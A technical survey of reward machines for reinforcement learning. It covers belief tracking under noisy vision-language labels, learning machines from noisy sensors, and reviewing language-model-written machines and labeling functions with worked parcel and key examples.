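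In the paper's worked example, the task is to reach a red object. Every object has a color and a shape, and the detector detects 90% of true propositions and falsely reports 5% of false ones. If it reports "red" without a shape, naive tracking moves to the accepting state, but 94% of the belief stays on the initial state because a red object must also have a shape. If it reports "red" and "circle" together, 84% of the belief moves to the accepting state.

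The reward is the change in the expected total reward so far. For a machine that gives a reward of 1 on success, the agent receives 0.5 when the probability of success rises from 0.2 to 0.7. If later evidence lowers that probability, the agent receives a negative reward, so a mistaken reward need not be permanent.

#### Results in three domains

The paper tested RM-VLM in three environments. GeoGrid is an 8 × 8 grid with colored circles and triangles. In OGBench-Scene, a simulated robot arm handles a drawer, a window, their locks and a cube. In MiniWorld-Pickup, the agent picks up balls and boxes in a 3D room. The agents learned from recorded episodes. The table gives average success rates over five training runs. "No machine" is the best result from three alternatives: imitating the recorded behavior, using GVL scores as the reward, and having the vision-language model judge success.

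| Task | No machine | Naive tracking | Independent updating | RM-VLM | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GeoGrid** | | | | | |
| Three triangles in order | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, repeatedly* | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All six objects, ordered by color | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Three colors in order, no triangles | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
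| **OGBench-Scene** | | | | | |
| Open the drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both, then lock them | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| The same, and open the window | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| **MiniWorld-Pickup** | | | | | |
| Three boxes in order | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| All six objects, ordered by color | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
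| Three balls in order, no boxes | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Ball, box, ball | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

\* Rounds completed, relative to the agent with true labels.

In GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup, the labels were accurate enough that naive tracking did as well as the belief. The belief helped only in OGBench-Scene, where the vision-language model was right about "drawer is open" on just 75% of frames and about "window is fully open" on just 59%. The window was not fully open on 64% of frames, so always answering "no" would have been more accurate.

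Knowledge of the environment probably made up for much of this. The machines in OGBench-Scene have extra states for conditions such as "unlocked", and the model classified the locks correctly on at least 97% of frames. While the drawer is known to be locked, a false report that it is open cannot complete the task. The agents with naive tracking and independent updating used machines without these extra states, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the belief.

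The small network corrected some of the errors in its training labels but not others. In GeoGrid, 5.5% of the vision-language model's positive labels were wrong, but almost none of the network's were. For the window, the network was right on 58% of frames, slightly less often than the model it learned from. Errors that vary from image to image can average out during training, but the network learns consistent errors as if they were correct labels.

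The weakest result in OGBench-Scene, 0.53 for closing and locking, also depended on the learning algorithm. With a different algorithm, RM-VLM reached 0.92 from the same labels but did worse on the two cube tasks. Adding GVL scores as a progress reward made little difference to the final results.

The paper also compares agents trained by direct interaction in GeoGrid with Li, Klassen and colleagues' *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), which learns its labeling function from human-labeled episodes and treats the predictions as correct. RM-VLM matched that method's final performance, but the test was easy because the labels in GeoGrid were nearly perfect.

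Experts wrote the propositions, machines and label probabilities that all these policies used. The paper tested the language model's versions separately, counting a machine as correct if it accepted the same minimal label sequences up to length 15. With the experts' propositions, the language model wrote correct machines in all 120 runs when it could write a separate small one for each independent subgoal, but in only 87 when it had to write a single machine. With its own propositions and separate machines, it succeeded in 114.

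#### A controlled test of accumulation

To measure the effect of errors directly, the experimenters took true labels for two GeoGrid tasks and flipped each proposition at random with a fixed probability. One task, the color-order task, requires all six objects, and the other requires three colors without touching a triangle.

| Task | Flip rate | Episodes with a wrong machine state, naive tracking | Success, naive | Success, independent updating | Success, RM-VLM |
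|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color order | 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Color order | 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Color order | 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| No triangles | 0.5% | 11% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| No triangles | 2% | 37% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| No triangles | 5% | 64% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

With naive tracking, the success rate was usually close to the share of episodes in which the machine state stayed correct. Using a belief over states is not automatically safer. Independent updating failed completely on the color-order task at 2% because its belief spread over too many states.

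The belief update also needs a reasonable estimate of the error rate. On the color-order task, assuming half the true rate did not lower success. Assuming twice the true rate lowered success by only 0.02 at a flip rate of 2%, but at 5% it lowered success from 0.52 to zero.

### Learning the machine from noisy labels

If the system has to learn the machine, detector errors can also corrupt the result. An ordinary learning method searches for a machine that explains every recorded episode, so it may add states and transitions to account for false alarms. Prob-IRM, which Parać and colleagues introduced in 2024, can leave unlikely episodes unexplained.

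Prob-IRM first converts each detector signal into a probability. In one example, a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee, but only 2 of the 108 cells have coffee. When the sensor signals coffee, it is therefore right with a probability of only about 0.65. Prob-IRM then draws several possible traces from these probabilities and gives more weight to traces that come up more often. A logic-based learning program searches for the machine that minimizes the sum of its own length and the weights of the traces it fails to explain.

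The agent trains with the current machine. When the machine's predictions differ too much from how episodes actually end, the system learns a new machine and restarts the policy. This allows for noisy labels but requires certainty about whether each episode ended in success, failure or neither.

The 2024 version used tables of value estimates and was tested only in the office gridworld. When the sensors for the first required events were noisy, it often matched agents with handmade machines, but it did worse on the harder tasks at high noise. When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, it became unreliable if fewer than about 75% of detections were correct. At 50%, the runs did not finish within 24 hours.

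The extended version, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, uses neural network policies and adds WaterWorld, where the agent must touch moving colored balls in a given order. The experiments covered perfect sensors and sensors whose detections were correct 90% or 80% of the time. These noise levels are lower than they sound, since at 80% the coffee sensor gives a false alarm on only about 0.5% of steps.

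With noise on the sensors for the first required events, Prob-IRM did about as well as a handmade machine on the three office tasks and three WaterWorld tasks, except when visiting four locations in order at 80%, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. An earlier method that treats labels as correct did much worse with noise, and a recurrent network failed all the office tasks. In a separate test at 80%, Prob-IRM handled sequences of up to three locations well, but its performance began to decline at four and was very poor at five. The chance of recording a successful episode without any label errors falls exponentially with the length of the sequence.

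In one test, the learned machine did better than the handmade one. The handmade coffee machine goes straight to success if coffee and the office appear in the same label. When the sensors for both are noisy, this shortcut adds a little false belief in success at every step, and the episode can end too early. The learned machine accumulated this belief more slowly. The parcel machine that accepts `door_opens` and `at_goal` together has a similar shortcut, so a designer with noisy sensors may prefer to require `door_opens` at an earlier step than `at_goal`.

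Prob-IRM still uses independent belief updating. If the agent stays at the coffee cell and the sensor repeats its signal, the belief that the agent has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96 without any new evidence. The paper reports that this had little practical effect in its experiments.

Even with accurate labels, a learned machine can omit a required event. If the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, the simplest machine that fits the data requires only the office. Similarly, if the door is the only way to the goal during training, the learned parcel machine may leave out the door. It would then reward a robot that bypasses the door in a building with another route.

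## Checking reward machines written by language models

A language model can write both the reward machine and the labeling function from a description of the task, but someone still has to check that the two fit together. ARM-FM, a system by Creus Castanver and colleagues, is a good test case because the paper prints its prompts and most of its machines and code. One model, the generator, drafts a reward machine, and another, the critic, lists its faults. They repeat this for several rounds, and a person can replace the critic in any round. A second pair of prompts produces the labeling functions in Python. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote all the machines except those for one large evaluation. During training, the agent receives the machine's rewards in addition to the environment's reward for completing the task.

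### "Holds" and "becomes true"

The generator's prompt requires events to be functions of the environment state and forbids using raw actions as events. Each Python function receives only the current environment and may use only a few listed attributes, such as the agent's position and the object it is carrying. A function can compute "door is open" but not "door was opened earlier" or "the agent lost the key", so the automaton has to store all the history.

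The two prompts for labeling functions disagree about what a function should return. The generator's prompt asks for "true" if the condition holds in the current state. The critic's prompt asks for "true" if and only if the condition becomes true there. For "the agent has the key", the two readings give:

| Step | Agent carries the key | Holds | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | false | false |
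| 2 | yes | true | true |
| 3 | yes | true | false |
| 4 | no | false | false |

A function of the current state cannot compute the last column, because steps 2 and 3 end in the same state if the agent waits after the pickup. All the printed functions test whether a condition holds.

Testing whether a condition is true often has the same effect as testing whether it becomes true, because the machine leaves its state the first time the condition is true. The two tests give different results when the condition is already true as the machine enters the state. For example, a machine might first wait for the robot to pick up a parcel and then for a door to open, and the door might already be open at the pickup. If the function tests whether the door is open, the machine moves on at the next step, but if it tests whether the door becomes open, the machine waits until the door has shut and opened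 again.

### A key that is lost before anyone finds it

In the UnlockToUnlock task, the agent needs a yellow key to open a yellow door. Behind that door is a red key, which opens a red door to the goal room. The machine has six states, u0 to u5, and each event moves it one state forward or one state back:

| State | Event that moves it forward | Event that moves it back |
|---|---|---|
| u0 | `got_y_key`, with a reward of 0.1 | none |
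| u1 | `door_y_opened`, with a reward of 0.2 | `lost_y_key`, with a penalty of 0.1 |
| u2 | `got_r_key`, with a reward of 0.1 | none |
| u3 | `door_r_opened`, with a reward of 0.2 | `lost_r_key`, with a penalty of 0.1 |
| u4 | `entered_goal_room`, with a reward of 0.3, or `got_ball`, with a reward of 1 | none |

The function `lost_y_key` returns true whenever the agent is not carrying a yellow key, including at the first step, before the agent has found one. The machine still works because it uses this function only in u1, which it enters when the agent has the key and leaves at the first step when the agent no longer has it. In u1, the function therefore returns true only at the step when the agent loses the key. The machine's state serves the same purpose as the stored bit in ABB's edge detector.

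The same function means something else in every other state:

| State | When `lost_y_key` is true |
|---|---|
| u0, looking for the yellow key | from the first step |
| u1, taking it to the door | when the agent loses the key |
| u2, looking for the red key | when the agent puts the yellow key down, which it must do because it can carry only one object |
| u3, taking the red key to its door | at every step |

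Suppose a designer also adds a penalty of 0.1 for `lost_y_key` in u0 to discourage losing the key. An agent that takes 50 steps to find the key then accumulates 3.95 in discounted penalties at γ = 0.99, while the machine's rewards for the whole task add up to at most 1.6. A transition from u2 back to u0 would be just as bad, because it would undo the agent's progress when the agent puts down a key it no longer needs. If a detector used this function to set a latch, "the key was never lost" would be false from the first step of every episode.

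The machine has a different problem at its end, where both events in u4 lead to u5. An agent that enters the goal room first gets 0.3 and can no longer get the machine's reward of 1 for the ball. If both events are true at the same step, the machine does not specify which reward applies. The agent still had to finish the task to get the environment's own reward, which may be why training succeeded anyway.

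### The missing drop in UnlockPickup

In a related task, UnlockPickup, GPT-4o's first machine had no transition for dropping the key after picking it up. A person pointed this out, the model added the transition, and the agent then solved the task.

The omission did not make the machine reward the wrong behavior, since the agent still needed the key to open the door. But if the agent dropped the key, the machine stayed in the "has the key" state and gave no reward for picking it up again. In ARM-FM, the policy receives a description of the current machine state, so that description would have directed the agent to open the door while the key lay on the floor.

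The prompts make this mistake easy to overlook. They ask for as few states and transitions as possible, with an `else` rule that covers all irrelevant events and leaves the state unchanged. The critic must look for missing cases, but a forgotten drop also falls under `else`, so the machine looks complete.

Adding the transition would let the agent collect the 0.1 pickup reward repeatedly by dropping the key and picking it up again, because a drop returns the machine to its starting state. The machine therefore gives −0.1 for losing the key, so the rewards for a pickup and a drop add up to zero.

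With discounting, the cancellation is only approximate. If the agent picks up the key and drops it one step later, it gains 0.1 − 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.001, and it gains more the longer it waits. Potential-based shaping with a potential of 0.1 for holding the key would cancel exactly, giving 0.099 for the pickup, −0.001 for each further step with the key and −0.1 for the drop. In practice, the error is small compared with a goal reward of 1.

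The printed machine for Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, has a larger error. It gives 0.2 when the gripper is near the object and 0.4 when it then grasps it. Letting go subtracts 0.4 and returns the machine to its starting state, so each round of approaching, grasping and letting go earns 0.2. Fifteen rounds earn 3.0, while carrying the object to the goal earns at most 2.9 from the machine. Creus Castanver and colleagues state that none of their machines has a loop with a positive total, but this one does. A person had already rescaled its rewards because the robot kept grasping the object without moving it. A penalty of 0.6 for letting go would bring the loop's total to zero, but the machine also allows a direct grasp worth only 0.4, so grasping directly and letting go would lose 0.2. The rewards become consistent on every path if letting go keeps its 0.4 penalty but returns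 the machine to the "near the object" state, and the direct grasp is raised to 0.6.

The printed reward machine for Craftium, a Minecraft-like world, assigns some rewards to the wrong transitions. The agent should collect wood, stone, iron and a diamond in that order. The machine attaches the rewards for the last three to transitions from u0 to u1, but its transitions for those items start from later states. As printed, it rewards only collecting wood. The trained agents completed the whole sequence, so the program that ran probably differed from the printed version.

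### The 1,000-task evaluation and its judge

To compare language models, Creus Castanver and colleagues took 1,000 tasks from XLand-MiniGrid, which generates grid worlds with varying goals and rules. One rule might turn a blue pyramid and a purple square into a red circle when they are placed next to each other. Open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families wrote a reward machine, labeling functions and state descriptions for each task. Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, judged whether these outputs were correct.

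Larger models did better, and Qwen3-32B was among the most reliable. Mistral-Small was better at writing machines than at writing the code for their events. The general trend is plausible, but the scores are not measured error rates, because no person corrected any of the 1,000 results and the paper does not compare the judge's verdicts with known answers. The judge is also from the same family as one of the best-scoring models, so it may overlook the same errors as that model.

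A judge that reads the code can easily accept `lost_y_key`, because the name sounds right and the function is correct in u1. To find the problem with reusing it, the judge has to work out what must be true in each state of the machine. To find the Meta-World loop, it has to add up the rewards along a path that spans several lines of the machine.

Studies of related tasks support this concern:

- *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked five models whether programs met their requirements, without running any tests. The models often rejected correct code, especially with more elaborate prompts, and sometimes accepted code with bugs.
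- *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) compared language-model judges with Vouch, a testing method, on simulators written by language models. When both accepted the same share of answers, 1.1% of those accepted by a judge of individual answers were wrong, compared with 0.2% for Vouch. For a judge of whole programs, the figures were 3.5% and 0.1%.
- Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, found that language models became less accurate at judging rules about the order of events when the events were further apart or when there were more rules and propositions. Small models that only labeled events, combined with a program that tracked the rules, matched or beat frontier models acting as judges.

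The last result suggests using a language model to draft the machine and an ordinary program to trace what it does.

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but some remain. In Parac and Ardon's test of Gemma-4-31B with its own propositions, the model got six machines wrong. They describe these machines as malformed, for instance because two transitions could apply at once. *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0* (2026) found similar faults when GPT-4, an older model, reconstructed random state machines with 5, 10 or 25 states from descriptions in words. The main faults were conflicting transitions and missing ones. A program can find both by checking every state against every label, and the check needs no information about the task.

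### Correcting a draft with real rewards

An earlier method, LARL-RM, treats the language model's automaton as a hint. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the environment already gives the correct rewards but that the agent does not know the reward machine that produces them. GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompted to act as a traffic expert, listed the steps for driving through an intersection, mapped them to propositions such as "green light" and "pedestrian", and then drafted an automaton of event sequences that might earn a reward.

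The system then searches for the smallest reward machine that explains the recorded rewards and is compatible with the draft. If the agent earns a positive reward for a sequence that the draft rules out, the draft is wrong, so the system adds the sequence to the prompt and asks for a new draft, up to a fixed number of times. In one test, the draft required the car to pass through a particular intersection, although it could reach its destination by another route. Adding such a sequence to the prompt led to a corrected draft. In two driving tasks with five runs each, the method sped up learning by about 30%. It also converges to an optimal policy if the episodes are long enough, however bad the drafts are.

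This check only finds drafts that are too strict. In the parcel example, a draft that includes "deliver the parcel" but omits the drop accepts every sequence that earns a reward, so the check finds no counterexample. LARL-RM can still learn the missing condition from episodes that end without a reward. ARM-FM cannot correct its machine this way because the machine supplies part of the reward, so a reviewer has to find the omission before training.

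### Reviewing a parcel machine

Suppose a language model writes this machine for the parcel task, with functions that receive only the current state:

| From | Event | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | `door_opened` | u1 | 0 |
| u1 | `dropped` | u2 (failed) | 0 |
| u1 | `at_goal` | u3 (done) | 1 |

The reviewer can start by describing what each function tests without relying on its name, and then list the states that use it:

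| Name | What the code tests | Used in | When the name is misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| `door_opened` | the door is open now | u0 | the door was open from the start |
| `dropped` | the grip is empty | u1 | the robot put the parcel down, or has not picked it up yet |
| `at_goal` | the robot is at the goal with the parcel in its grip | u1 | never |

This comparison also exposes problems in ARM-FM's code. `entered_goal_room` tests whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns, which is correct only if the goal room is there. In another task, `door_unlocked` is true if any door in the grid is unlocked, so it would be true from the start if the grid had a second door that started unlocked.

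#### Short traces with known answers

Next, a person writes down a few short episodes and the reward each should earn, preferably before looking at the machine. They should include a robot that stands still, which catches a guard that fires at once, and a label for the initial state if the program reads one. The parcel starts in the robot's grip unless the table says otherwise:

| Episode | Correct reward | Draft | First repair | Second repair |
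|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the door, let it shut, deliver | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open the door, drop, pick up, deliver | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop, pick up, open the door, deliver | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop as the door opens, pick up at the next step, deliver | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to a shelf, pick up the parcel there, open the door, deliver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The draft ignores any drop before u1. Adding a transition from u0 to u2 on `dropped`, with priority over `door_opened`, fixes two episodes but breaks the last one, because the grip is empty while the robot walks to the shelf. This is the same mistake as using `lost_y_key` in u0.

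The second repair replaces `dropped` with the original event `drop`, which the labeling function computes from the whole step. If the functions can receive only the current state, the designer can instead add a starting state to the reward machine for "not picked up yet" and test for an empty grip only after the pickup. This works as long as the parcel can leave the grip only by falling.

The reviewer should also test the case where the robot reaches the goal at the same step that the door opens. The correct reward depends on whether the designer wants `O door_opens` or `Y O door_opens`. The draft follows neither consistently. It gives no reward at that step, but if the episode continues and the robot stays there, the draft gives the reward one step later because `at_goal` is still true.

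#### Two events in one label

Mutually exclusive transitions can still give the wrong result when two events coincide. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) generates random reward machines and keeps them deterministic by adding the negation of each transition's proposition to all the other transitions from the same state. If two of these propositions are true at once, neither transition applies and the machine stays in its current state.

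For the parcel machine in *ready*, this rule gives the guards `drop ∧ ¬at_goal` and `at_goal ∧ ¬drop`. Suppose the parcel falls and bounces back into the grip as the robot reaches the goal, so the label contains both propositions. Neither guard holds, so the machine stays in *ready*. At the next step, `drop` is false and `at_goal` is still true, so the machine gives a reward of 1 despite the drop. With the guards `drop` and `at_goal ∧ ¬drop`, the machine would instead move to *failed*. The rule does less harm in the random machines of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, whose propositions describe conditions that last more than one step, such as "carrying a red key".

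#### Comparing the two encodings

The reviewer can also have the model write the task in both encodings, one with the event `drop` and one with a latch that reports `never_dropped`. A program feeds the same events to both versions and compares their rewards at every step.

For small machines, the comparison can cover traces of every length. The program starts with both versions in their initial states, tries all eight combinations of `drop`, `door_opens` and `at_goal`, and repeats this for every new pair of states it reaches. The original parcel machine and the version with a latch reach six pairs, which makes 48 comparisons. If the rewards match in all 48, the two versions give the same rewards on every trace.

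Random traces are useful when the detector is a larger program whose memory the reviewer cannot list. Suppose the detector sets its latch after building the label, so `never_dropped` is still true at the step of the drop. The rewards then differ only if the first drop and an arrival at the goal happen at the same step, after the door has opened. If each event is independently true at half of the steps, a long random trace has a 1/9 chance of revealing the error, and at least one of 100 traces will almost certainly reveal it. If each event is true at 1% of steps, the chance is about 0.25% per trace, and there is a 78% chance that none of 100 traces reveals the error. The reviewer should therefore make events much more frequent in the random traces than they are in real episodes.

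The two encodings can agree and both be wrong. If the model takes "without ever dropping it" to mean "not dropped since the last pickup", it may write that condition in both. The episode in which the robot opens the door, drops the parcel, picks it up and delivers it would reveal the mistake, because a person decided the correct reward for that episode.

When two drafts disagree on a trace, that trace makes a good question for the person who set the task. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) builds a learning method on this idea. In its example, a robot picks up and delivers objects. One candidate formula requires a delivery after every pickup, and another also forbids a second pickup before that delivery. Asking the user about the trace "pickup, pickup, delivery" eliminates one of the formulas. Across 36 target formulas, the method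 needed an average of 6.2 questions after ten initial examples when it could use any trace in a question. The answers came from a simulated user that made no mistakes, so the method may need more questions with real users.

If the model revises its draft using the failed traces, it may fix those cases without fixing the underlying error, as happened in the first repair above. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well AI agents write formal specifications, guards against this by showing the agent some test cases and hiding a larger set until the final evaluation. A reviewer of the parcel machine could likewise show the model the episodes that start with the parcel in the grip and withhold the one that starts at the shelf.
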